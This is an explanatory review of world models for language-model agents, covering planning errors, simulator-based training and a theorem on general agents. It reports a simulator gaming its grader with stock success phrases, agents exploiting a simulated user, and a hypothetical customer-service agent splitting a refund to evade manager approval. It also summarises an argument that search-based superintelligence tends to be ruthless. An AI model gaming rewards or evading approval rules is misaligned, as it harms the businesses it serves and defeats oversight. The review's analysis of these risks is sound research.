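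Song and Cai argue that such a sudden drop in success counts against gradual error accumulation. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because errors that accumulate over many steps can also produce a sharp drop. If each step is correct with independent probability $p$, reducing $p$ from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the chance of getting 40 steps right, $p^{40}$, from 67% to 13%. Song and Cai also chose the puzzle for their main test partly because success had dropped sharply in a pilot, and they claim a "phase transition" only for the settings they tested. Stronger models did not always last longer, although the abstract suggests they did. GPT-4o-mini's drop came at about 19, later than GPT-4o's at about 16.

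The more robust finding is that the agents' records were inaccurate despite regular observation. Replanning protects an agent from errors about things it can see, but it also needs a reliable record of hidden state.

### How planners select for errors

Even a world model whose errors average zero will make a planner too optimistic. Suppose $k$ actions are equally good, and the predicted value of each has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. The planner picks the action with the highest predicted value, for which the noise was probably positive. On average, the chosen action's predicted value is too high by about $0.85s$ for $k = 3$, $1.54s$ for $k = 10$ and $2.5s$ for $k = 100$.

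If every action is worth 60 points and $s = 10$, the best of three looks worth about 68, the best of ten 75 and the best of a hundred 85. The chosen action is still worth only 60, but the agent loses nothing by choosing it because the others are worth the same. The overestimates do harm when the model is less accurate about the worse actions.

Suppose a familiar action is worth 60 points and the model predicts this exactly. The alternatives are unfamiliar actions worth 50 points each, and the model's predictions for them have noise of $s = 10$. With one alternative, the planner wrongly prefers it 16% of the time. With ten alternatives, at least one looks better than the familiar action 82% of the time, and with a hundred this is almost certain. Searching more widely therefore makes the decision worse, an effect called model exploitation even though no intent is involved.

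Looking further ahead adds to the problem. With four possible actions at each of three steps, there are 64 plans to compare, and each plan's predicted value contains errors from all three steps. Plans that share steps have correlated errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it implies that one policy is better than another when the reverse is true in the real environment. By this definition, even a large prediction error is harmless if it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It finds no general condition that rules out exploitation for small sets, but under a looser definition it derives a "safe horizon" within which an agent can avoid it.

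#### Remedies from reinforcement learning

The usual remedy is to make the planner distrust uncertain predictions. Developers train an ensemble, meaning several world models with different starting weights or data samples, and measure how much they disagree. The planner then scores an action by

$$\text{mean predicted value} - \lambda \times \text{standard deviation across the ensemble},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is. In the example above, an unfamiliar action with an average prediction of 65 and a spread of 10 scores 55 when $\lambda = 1$. The familiar action has no spread and keeps its score of 60, so the planner chooses it.

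Averaging also reduces noise. If the errors of five models were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{5}$, or $0.45s$. But models trained on the same data often share errors. If they were trained on the records of the clerks who marked in-stock orders "priority", they would all wrongly predict that priority makes orders ship sooner, and their predictions would differ too little to give much sign of the error. Sampling one language model several times is an even weaker check, because every sample comes from the same weights. A large penalty also makes the agent avoid good actions merely because they are unfamiliar.

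Short rollouts also help because they give the planner fewer errors to select from. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a more ambitious remedy, treating training as a game in which one player improves the simulator while an opposing policy looks for situations where the simulator is wrong. This directs training towards the errors a planner would find, which average accuracy can miss.

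Agents can also exploit language models used as simulators. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents trained with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user's replies varied little, the agent earned higher rewards sooner, but its real competence deteriorated as it learned to get favourable answers from that model. An agent trained with more varied replies coped better with users played by other models.

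A planner can also exploit a world model's omissions. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues point out that a model that predicts task reward can represent two situations identically even when they differ in a fact that determines whether an action is safe. Searching further cannot recover that fact, and every model in an ensemble may lack it.

### When the agent has a perfect simulator

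In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of the environment to test whether they could use accurate predictions. An agent could try actions in the copy and see their effects without changing the real environment. If access to the copy lowered the agent's success, inaccurate predictions could not be the reason.

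They tested nine models that accept both images and text, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The four agentic tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, finding a target in a 3D building, moving objects with a robot arm, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each model worked in three modes:

- **Invisible.** The agent did not know about the simulator and could only act in the real environment.
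- **Optional.** The prompt described the simulator, and the agent decided at each turn whether to simulate or act.
- **Forced.** The prompt told the agent to simulate its actions before carrying them out.

The table shows success rates over all four tasks, and how often each agent used the simulator at least once when it was optional.

| Model | Episodes with a simulation, optional mode | Success, invisible | Success, optional | Success, forced |
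|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

When the simulator was optional, six of the nine models did worse, by 4 to 8 points. Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average, by 1 and 2 points. Forcing agents to use the simulator lowered the average for all nine models.

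The study also included questions about images, such as how objects are arranged in space. For these, the simulator was Wan2.1, a video-generating model that can make mistakes. Five of the nine models called it for fewer than 1% of questions, and GPT-5 never did. The paper's often-quoted figure that some agents use simulation in under 1% of cases comes from these questions, not from the tasks where agents could use the exact copy. Access to Wan2.1 changed average accuracy by at most one point.

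#### How the agents misused it

Qian and colleagues report that agents misused about 15% of predicted rollouts. They compared attempts with and without the simulator, labelled the main cause in 60 cases by hand, and had GPT-4o label the rest. GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels in about 82% of the hand-labelled cases.

In the agentic tasks, agents often kept replanning or repeated the same actions without making progress. Some misread the simulated result or lost sight of the goal. Agents also tended to use simulation to confirm one idea instead of comparing several. Qian and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to decide what to simulate, how to interpret the result and when to act on it.

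Success was lower when agents made more simulator calls, but this doesn't show that the calls caused the failures. An agent is likely to simulate more when it is already stuck.

#### How much the exact copy isolates

The exact copy rules out prediction error in the agentic tasks, but other features of the experiment could still have lowered the scores. Each attempt was limited to 15 turns, including simulations. In forced mode, GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations and 14.4 turns per attempt, which left about two turns for real actions. Its fall from 27% to 4% is therefore weak evidence about how well it understood the simulations. GPT-5 averaged 4.4 simulations and 11.3 turns, so the limit explains its nine-point fall less fully.

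The prompt also described the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", although the output was exact. An agent that gave the simulation little weight was therefore partly following instructions.

The results are also noisy. In the 3D navigation task, Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the optional simulator in only one of 300 episodes, yet 46 episodes changed from failure to success and 47 from success to failure. Almost all of these changes must come from the different prompt or from chance. GPT-5's best result, a rise from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake, has the same problem. Twelve episodes changed to success and four to failure, but GPT-5 used the simulator in only 13 episodes, so at least three of the 16 changes did not come from simulation.

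Despite these problems, the study gives good evidence that a perfect simulator does not automatically help an agent. Llama-4-Maverick simulated in nearly every episode and lost eight points, which is more than chance would easily explain. Nguyen and colleagues' desktop experiment supports this too, because real future screenshots brought only modest gains even when the agent did not have to decide when to look ahead. The evidence that GPT-5 was a true exception is much weaker.

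### WorldEvolver's attempt at a repair

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, tried to improve both the predictions and the way agents use them. Their system, WorldEvolver, leaves the weights of the agent and the world model unchanged and improves what the world model sees in its prompt. At each step:

1. The agent drafts an action.
2. Software retrieves up to five past transitions with similar actions, along with rules learned from earlier mistakes.
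3. The world model uses these to predict the result of the draft action.
4. A filter shows the agent the prediction only if the world model's confidence is high enough.
5. The agent chooses its final action, which may differ from the draft, and carries it out.
6. Software stores the real result. If it differs from the prediction, a language model writes a rule to prevent the same mistake.

The agent no longer has to decide when to simulate, and unreliable predictions are less likely to mislead it. The confidence score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the world model gave to the tokens it generated. This score can stay high even when the model is unsure about a crucial token. For example, a prediction with 99 tokens at probability 0.99 and one at 0.1 has a confidence score of 0.97, even if the uncertain token is the one that states whether a door is locked.

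With the open model Gemma-4-26B, the share of predictions that matched exactly rose from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld. Some of this improvement is probably in wording, since past transitions show the model how the game phrases its replies. Scores for similarity in meaning rose less, from 68 to 80 in ALFWorld and from 52 to 74 in ScienceWorld.

Task success improved much less. Zhang and colleagues tested two styles of agent, giving each five attempts per task. With Gemma, success rose by about 2 points in ALFWorld and 8 in ScienceWorld. With GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, success rose in two of the four comparisons and fell in the other two, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all four. Without the confidence filter, GPT-5.4-mini did worse than with no world model in three of the four comparisons.

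Prediction accuracy and task success are only loosely connected. When Zhang and colleagues erased the memories before each new session, the share of predictions that matched exactly in ScienceWorld fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. In the planning test, they erased the memories before each new task, and success fell by only about one point. The agent could still learn during its five attempts at a task and correct many mistakes after seeing the real result. An agent can succeed even when most of its predicted states are wrong, as GPT-4o-mini did in the Hybrid World-Model Planning experiments.

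In a separate test, an agent's choices matched a teacher's less often with noisy predictions and more often with perfect ones. This seems to conflict with the results from the exact copy, but this agent received each prediction without spending a turn, and the true next observation may have revealed which action the teacher took.

### Which limits are likely to last

Misuse of correct predictions looks temporary, because the models in Qian and colleagues' study are now old and none had been trained to use a simulator. Qian and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could reward an agent for simulating at useful moments and penalise needless calls. *Imagine-then-Plan* already uses reinforcement learning to teach an agent how far ahead to simulate. Developers can also reduce the loss of hidden state by recording it outside the language model, as Trace2Env does.

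Prediction errors will still compound, and planners will still tend to select actions whose values are overestimated, but neither effect sets a fixed limit on how far ahead an agent can plan. At 95% accuracy per step, a ten-step rollout has about a 60% chance of being entirely correct if errors are independent. A 50-step rollout has about the same chance at 99% accuracy, as does a 500-step rollout at 99.9%. Halving the noise in predicted values also halves the planner's average overestimate. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, that overestimate grows slowly as the search widens, from about $2.5s$ for a hundred actions to about $3.9s$ for ten thousand. It would grow faster if the noise included rare but very large errors.

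Environments that magnify errors limit lookahead more strictly. With $L = 1.2$, making each step's prediction ten times more accurate extends the useful horizon by only about 13 steps. Better models can keep extending the horizon, but every further 13 steps or so requires another tenfold improvement in accuracy.

It is unclear which of these cases describes the environments where agents work. *Agentic World Modeling* points out that most benchmarks report success at one fixed horizon and don't measure how performance declines as the horizon grows. The survey also describes a different kind of drift in social settings, where people's commitments and alliances can gradually disappear from the simulation. An agent trying to anticipate its operators over several days would need a world model that keeps track of those commitments and alliances.

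## Training agents inside simulated environments

Developers can train an agent in a world model before deployment, as well as using the model for lookahead while the agent is working. They can then deploy the trained agent without the world model. An agent practising in a simulated shop, for example, can place thousands of wrong orders without charging anyone's card.

Practice with a language-model simulator repeats a cycle:

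1. The agent receives a task and a starting observation, and chooses an action.
2. The simulator predicts what the environment would return. The agent treats this as real and acts again, until the session ends.
3. A program or another language model assigns the session a reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.
5. From time to time, developers run the updated agent in the real environment and use the results to correct the simulator.

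In the notation of Lu and colleagues, step 4 usually lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\sum_t A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where the advantage $A_t$ measures how much better a session went than other attempts at the same task. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25. Actions in the successful attempt have an advantage of 0.75 and become more probable. Actions in the others have an advantage of −0.25 and become less probable.

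Some systems leave out step 5, which is risky. As the policy changes, it reaches situations that the simulator's training data didn't cover, and training can then reward actions that the simulator overrates.

### Qwen-AgentWorld

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026) presents a language model built to simulate environments for agents. The model comes in two sizes: one with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, and one with 397 billion, about 17 billion of them active. It covers seven kinds of environment: web search, Linux terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites, desktop operating systems, and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to other software. All observations are text, so a phone screen appears as a list of its elements.

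The Qwen Team collected more than 10 million recorded sessions from its own virtual machines, public recordings and earlier model development. Training had three stages:

1. **Continual pre-training.** The model learned to predict the environment's responses in recorded sessions. It also read specialist texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control, because simulating a hospital's software requires some medical knowledge. Many tool responses mostly repeat the request, so the team trained on only 5% to 10% of the tokens in those.
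2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** About 7,100 examples taught the model to reason about an action's effects before predicting the response.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** On about 92,000 examples, a language model graded each prediction for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. These grades made up 90% of the reward, and programs that checked for correct answers supplied the rest.

During the third stage, the simulator began to exploit its grader by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions. These phrases raised the grade without making the predictions more accurate. The team reduced this with the program checks and stricter rules for content with one right answer.

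#### Results on the team's own benchmark

AgentWorldBench contains 2,170 prediction tasks taken from real sessions of five strong models on nine existing agent benchmarks. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 58.3 for GPT-5.4 and 57.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Web search was the hardest environment, with no model scoring above 38. On phones, websites and desktops, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model came fifth.

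The lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much. The Qwen models' gains from this training are larger, from 54.7 to 58.7 for the big model and from 47.7 to 56.4 for the small one. However, the Qwen Team built both the models and the benchmark, and the benchmark's grader uses the same five criteria that the third training stage rewarded. Some of the improvement may come from learning what such graders score highly.

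The same doubt applies to a test of generalisation. When the team ran the reinforcement learning stage on terminal sessions alone, scores also rose by 5 to 12 points on MCP tools, software engineering and web search. The model may have learned something general about how computers respond to actions, or it may have learned the grader's general preferences.

#### Training agents in the simulator

The results for agents trained in the simulator are better evidence, because the team tested them on separate agent benchmarks. The table shows scores for agents with 35 billion parameters. Claw-Eval and QwenClawBench test everyday digital work such as scheduling and sorting email. Tool Decathlon and MCPMark test how well agents use software tools, and WideSearch tests how well they collect facts from many web pages into a table.

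| Benchmark | Before | After plain simulation | After controlled simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 69.7 | not reported |
| QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 55.0 | not reported |
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| WideSearch | 34.0 | not reported | 50.3 |

The simulator's quality mattered. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, simulated the environment, the agent gained only 1.3 points on Claw-Eval and none on QwenClawBench.

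In controlled simulation, the developer adds instructions to the simulator's prompt. For example, the developer might have it return an error at a certain turn, or deliver a long list in several parts so that the agent has to ask for the rest. With MCP tools, plain simulation helped little or not at all, while controlled simulation clearly helped. The instructions make practice harder, but they also specify the final state that counts as success, so they may help partly by making the simulator more accurate.

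For web search, the team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, such as a ranking of smartphone models in 2029. The agent can't answer from memory because the facts don't exist outside the simulation. Training on them is also less likely to teach the agent falsehoods about the real world than training on made-up search results about real companies. The databases also supply the correct answers used to compute the reward.

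#### Simulated against real practice

According to the paper's abstract, training in simulation surpassed training in real environments alone. The evidence for this claim is one comparison on WideSearch, in which the agent trained in fictional worlds reached 50.3% and the agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6%.

The simulator was instructed to give only partial answers in its search results, so the agent had to open pages to find the rest. Over training, it went from opening about 2.5 pages per session to 4. The agent trained on the live search engine often found enough in the search results, and went from 2.5 pages to 1.5. WideSearch requires complete tables, so opening pages helps. The result shows that training designed to teach a useful habit can work better than ordinary training. A developer might get some of the same benefit by shortening the results of a real search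 engine.

The comparison also covers only the first 60 training steps of one model, and the live-trained agent might have caught up later. The questions must have differed too, since a question about a fictional world has no answer on the real web.

### Synthetic sessions for web agents

*WebEvolver* (2025) trains a web agent and its world model together. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the world model as a virtual web server that generates practice sessions. Training the two together should help the world model keep up as the agent changes. Once deployed, the agent can use the same world model for lookahead. WebEvolver improved self-training agents on three web benchmarks.

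*WebSynthesis* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses tree search to produce training examples rather than to choose live actions. A policy proposes actions, a world model predicts each next page, and a reward model scores the result. The software stores predicted pages by address, so a page looks the same when the search returns to it. It then extracts successful sessions from the finished tree, along with sessions in which the agent takes a wrong turn and goes back. The agent learns to imitate both kinds, and its final policy runs without the search.

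Trained on about 4,000 synthetic sessions, the agent solved 20.15% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. OS-Genesis-7B, trained on 7,400 sessions from real environments, solved 18.66%. These percentages are multiples of 1/134, which suggests the agents differed by only two tasks out of 134. Gao and colleagues also first trained their agent to understand web pages. The same training raised OS-Genesis's performance by 33.4%, so it may explain the lead better than the simulated sessions do.

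### Predicted experiments as rewards

A simulator can also stand in for an experiment that is too expensive to repeat. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* trains Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to the way other language models are trained. A proposal's true value is its gain

$$g = b - \ell,$$

where $b$ is the prediction loss of a reference model and $\ell$ is the loss after the change. Measuring the gain means training a model. The researchers estimate that one such run takes about 45 hours on a high-end chip, and that reinforcement learning would need 25,600 of them. That is about 1.15 million chip-hours, at a cost of more than $16 million.

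They replaced most of these runs with a research world model, a language model with fixed weights that reads the records of past experiments and predicts the gain from a new proposal. The reward is the scaled predicted gain, with a bonus for unusual proposals and a penalty for repeated or unworkable ones.

The research world model starts with 100 real records. At intervals, the researchers carry out the current proposals with the highest predicted gains and add the measured results to the records. The real experiments therefore focus on the predictions most likely to mislead training. Without these updates, the research world model eventually ranked proposals worse than random guessing.

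The researchers tested the trained model on tasks it had not seen and measured the real gains. On conventional language models, its proposals reduced loss by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. GPT-6-sol's proposals reduced loss by 6.5, or by 6.2 when GPT-6-sol could read 300 real records. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B's proposals had increased loss by an average of 7.9.

The trained model's advantage over GPT-6-sol is that its successes are larger. In direct comparisons, it beat GPT-6-sol with records only 51.7% of the time, and 39% of its proposals did harm, compared with 30% of GPT-6-sol's. It won 72% of comparisons on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing word by word.

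### Moving prediction into the policy

In all these systems, the simulator is separate from the agent it trains. Developers can also train the agent itself to predict what its actions will do, hoping this will help it choose better ones.

#### Learning from untried actions

An agent trained only by imitation sees what experts did, but never what would have happened otherwise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, have the agent find out. At each state $s_i$ in an expert's session, the agent proposes several alternative actions $a_i^j$. Software carries them out and records the resulting states $s_i^j$. The agent then learns to predict those states by minimising

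$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWM}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j).$$

An agent learning to book flights might enter an invalid date and learn to predict the error message, which requires no reward. The same weights $\theta$ are then trained to imitate the expert's actions, and the finished agent outputs only actions.

Agents that had learned to predict beat those trained by imitation alone on all eight benchmarks and with all three small models tested. The gains ranged from about 1 point on a search task to 18 points on WebShop, where one model rose from 41.8% to 60.2%. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 63.3% to 78.1%. The agents that had learned to predict also stayed ahead after later reinforcement learning.

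Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to prefer the expert's action to the alternatives, without using the alternatives' results. This reached 53.1% on WebShop, compared with 58.6% when the same model learned to predict the results. The results therefore seem to teach the model more than which actions to avoid. However, an agent can gather this data safely only where mistakes are harmless.

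#### Predicting during reinforcement learning

Lu and colleagues use data that reinforcement learning already produces, since every action in a practice session comes with its result. Their method adds a prediction loss to the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}}, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{\bar R}{R_{\max}},$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward on a task and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible. If the agent succeeds in three attempts out of four, $\lambda$ is 0.25. Prediction therefore matters most on tasks where the agent is still failing.

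Observations contain many details that nobody could predict, such as product codes. The standard loss for a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Under this loss, a token with $p = 0.01$ has almost the largest possible influence on training. Lu and colleagues use $1-p$ instead, which makes that token's influence about 100 times smaller. They also ignore tokens that the model already predicts confidently, and train only on the results of actions the policy was unsure about.

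Besides the ALFWorld gains, the method raised WebShop success from 60.6% to 68.6% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 66.5% to 70.5% for one with 7 billion. With a stronger reinforcement learning algorithm, the larger model gained only one point on ALFWorld, from 90.8% to 91.8%. On questions that required searching for information, a 3-billion-parameter model also gained about one point.

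#### Writing forecasts before acting

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write a forecast before it acts. The forecast describes what should happen if the agent follows its plan and gives a probability $q$ that the plan will succeed. Teaching the model this format in the final stages of training produced forecasts that looked sensible but were often wrong, a problem the researchers call the format-capability gap.

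Their solution begins earlier. They take a large number of recorded sessions and insert summaries of what happened later, so that the model learns to write the summary before seeing the events. The objective is ordinary next-token prediction. A second stage teaches the model to produce forecasts in a fixed format. Reinforcement learning then rewards forecasts whose key words appear in the later session, and adds a reward for realistic confidence,

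$$R_{\text{calib}} = I - (q - I)^2,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. A forecast with $q = 0.9$ earns 0.99 after a success and −0.81 after a failure. With $q = 0.2$, a failure costs only 0.04.

Zhang and colleagues report that a 2-billion-parameter model did better on both search and mathematics with this training than with other methods. However, the policy also earns reward for steps at which it states high confidence. This could encourage overconfidence, and only the calibration reward counters it.

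#### Training a simulator and using it as an agent

The Qwen Team trained a model only to simulate environments, then tested it as an agent without further training. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a Linux terminal, was 39.6%, up from 33.3% before the simulation training. Its Claw-Eval score rose from 53.6 to 64.9, although the simulation training included no tasks of that kind.

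Better predictions may explain the improvement. When the model's written reasoning predicted a result before it acted in the terminal, the prediction was right 78.3% of the time after the training, up from 69.9%. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the address. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and it ran out of time. Afterwards, it correctly predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the route, and it fixed the list of valid addresses instead. However, the team compared the model only with the version from before the training, so some of the gain may come from extra practice at reasoning in general.

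### The theorem on general agents

These methods train a policy to predict. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned to predict, however its developers trained it.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the full state. The agent is a policy that receives a goal and always makes the same choice in the same situation. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. The number $n$ is the goal depth.

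The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any policy could have. With $\delta = 0.1$, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible policy.

#### How to recover a world model

The proof gives a way to work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and an observer who doesn't know this gives the agent a choice of two goals:

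- Step left, then press the button ten times, with the door opening at most $r$ times.
- Step right, then press the button ten times, with the door opening more than $r$ times.

The agent's first step shows which goal it is pursuing. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, so for $r = 2$ a perfect agent steps right. The chance of at most three is 65%, so for $r = 3$ it steps left. The observer sees the choice change at three out of ten and estimates the probability as 0.3. With more presses, the estimate becomes more precise. A less competent agent changes its choice less reliably, which makes the estimate noisier.

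For a true transition probability $P$ and an estimate $\hat P$, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, this gives the following maximum errors:

| | $n = 11$ | $n = 101$ | $n = 1{,}001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta = 0.1$ | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| $\delta = 0.9$ | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The bound shrinks as the agent becomes more competent or can pursue goals with more steps. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one must have an accurate model of its environment if it can maintain that rate on goals with a thousand steps.

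The bound is weak for rare events. If $P = 0.001$, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the bound allows an error of up to 0.005, five times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense and still contain almost no information about how likely a one-in-a-thousand accident is.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the competence assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

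#### What the theorem does not show

The theorem doesn't apply to every successful agent. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals concerning only the next step without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The theorem may also not cover an agent that is good at only one narrow job, because the proof requires competence at a range of goals.

The theorem also does not show that any existing language model meets its conditions. Meeting them depends on competence at deep goals, and a web agent that fails most long tasks could fall well short. Nor does the theorem establish how an agent uses the knowledge in its policy, and the agent might not plan with it.

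The assumption that the agent sees everything is a serious restriction for web agents, which see only part of the state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes it and allows agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. But Cifuentes points out an oddity: the goals still refer to the hidden state, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be perfect without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. The extension is therefore weak evidence about a web agent that can't see what is stored on the server.

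Despite these limits, the theorem weakens the argument that language models are safe because they have no world model. In environments of this kind, an agent needs a world model to be competent at a wide range of long tasks. If language-model agents reach that level, they will have one, even if nobody gave them a simulator.

### Explicit and implicit world models after training

Training can turn an explicit world model into an implicit one. Once trained, the agent from the fictional worlds no longer calls its simulator, so whatever it learned there about how searches behave is held in its weights.

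A developer could also go the other way and use Lu and colleagues' policy as an explicit world model by prompting it to predict the next observation, since it was trained on that task. The forecasts in *Internalizing the Future* fall between the two categories because people can read them before the agent acts, but they are part of the policy's own output. Because of the format-capability gap, a forecast can look convincing even when the model has little ability to predict what will happen.

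In principle, the theorem offers a way to recover an implicit world model from any sufficiently capable agent. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could help people check agents that understand an environment better than their supervisors do. But the proof uses about $n$ goals for each transition probability, where $n$ is the depth of the goals. Even the test environment, with 20 states and 5 actions, has 2,000 possible transitions, which would require about 100,000 goals at a depth of 50. A website has far too many states for this, so checking a web agent would require a method that recovers only the predictions that matter for a particular decision.

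## How the combination could produce dangerous goal pursuit

A world model predicts outcomes but does not rank them, so even a perfect one pursues nothing by itself. If a hybrid agent pursues a goal nobody intended, that goal must come from another component or from how the components are combined.

### Goal, beliefs, search and action

People often picture an AI agent as a single indivisible thing, like a person. In *Decomposing Agency* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, owencb argues that this is only one possible design. The essay divides agency into goals, an understanding of the situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act, and these can come from different places. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma, for example, the patient's wishes supply the goal and the doctor supplies the rest. WebDreamer divides the work further:

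| Part of agency | What supplies it in WebDreamer |
|---|---|
| Goal | The user's instruction, as the value function interprets it |
| Beliefs | The current page, the history and the world model's predictions |
| Search | The policy, which proposes actions, and the software that compares their scores |
| Action | The browser |

A system can produce plans without having goals of its own, much as someone who wants to fit better locks can work out how a burglar would break into a house. But owencb adds that it may be hard in practice to build a strong general planner without accidentally training some goal into it.

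An unintended goal can also arise without any such accident. Suppose a company uses a hybrid agent for customer service, and a customer asks for a $500 refund. A manager must approve any refund over $100, but the software doesn't enforce this rule, so the agent could issue five refunds of $100. The value function, prompted to judge whether the customer's request is complete, gives 0.5 to a predicted page showing "awaiting approval" and 1.0 to one showing "refund issued", so the agent splits the refund. It evades the manager because the score leaves out the rule and the search favours whatever scores highest, even though no component has the goal of evading managers.

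The language model can also introduce a goal of its own if, for instance, training has given it a tendency to please customers at the company's expense. In WebDreamer, the same model proposes and scores the actions, so this tendency would affect both steps and the scoring would not be an independent check. Model exploitation can also lead the planner to a harmful action.

Lookahead would prevent some harm, because an agent that predicts that a click will refund the wrong customer can avoid the click. But an agent with an unintended goal would also make fewer mistakes, including fewer of the ones that would alert its operators. Lookahead also supports longer plans, because the agent can take a step that achieves nothing immediately, such as requesting access to the payments system, when a later step depends on it.

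Lookahead also changes how the agent chooses its actions. A reactive agent does what its training has made likely, so it would probably ask the manager, as most customer service staff would. A hybrid agent carries out the candidate action with the best predicted result, even if staff would rarely take it.

### The argument from imitation and search

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of future AI that learns as brains do, thinks this difference matters a great deal. He set out the argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and more briefly in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. It runs roughly as follows:

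1. Random actions almost never accomplish anything difficult. If an AI does difficult things, something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. The AI has learned to do what skilled people would do, or it searches for actions that achieve an objective.
3. Imitation carries over human restraint along with human skill, because most of the people being imitated are not ruthless.
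4. Search does not carry over restraint. It selects whatever achieves the objective, unless the designers find a way to prevent this.
5. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people have already worked out, so superintelligence will have to rely on search.
6. Superintelligence will therefore be ruthless by default.

"Search" here covers both planning with a model and reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that earns reward. Byrnes argues that these methods turn mild objectives into extreme ones. For example, a penalty for lying becomes in effect a penalty for being caught.

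Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their ability from imitation, and illustrates this with made-up probabilities. A model with random weights might have a $10^{-50}$ chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem. After learning to predict human text, it succeeds 0.1% of the time. Training on human or AI feedback raises this to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%.

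These steps can be compared in nats, a logarithmic unit in which each nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. Imitation contributes about 108 nats, feedback 2.3 and the final reinforcement learning 3.4, so imitation accounts for about 95% of the total. The last step still turns a model that nearly always fails into a useful one. It is also the step that worries Byrnes most about current language models, because it rewards success by any means, including cheating.

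The second premise is weaker than it looks. When a commenter asked why there should be only two explanations, Byrnes replied that conventional programming can also do impressive things but probably won't lead to superintelligence, and that many people would be working on another promising approach if one existed. His reply gives a reason to think nobody has a third method yet, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

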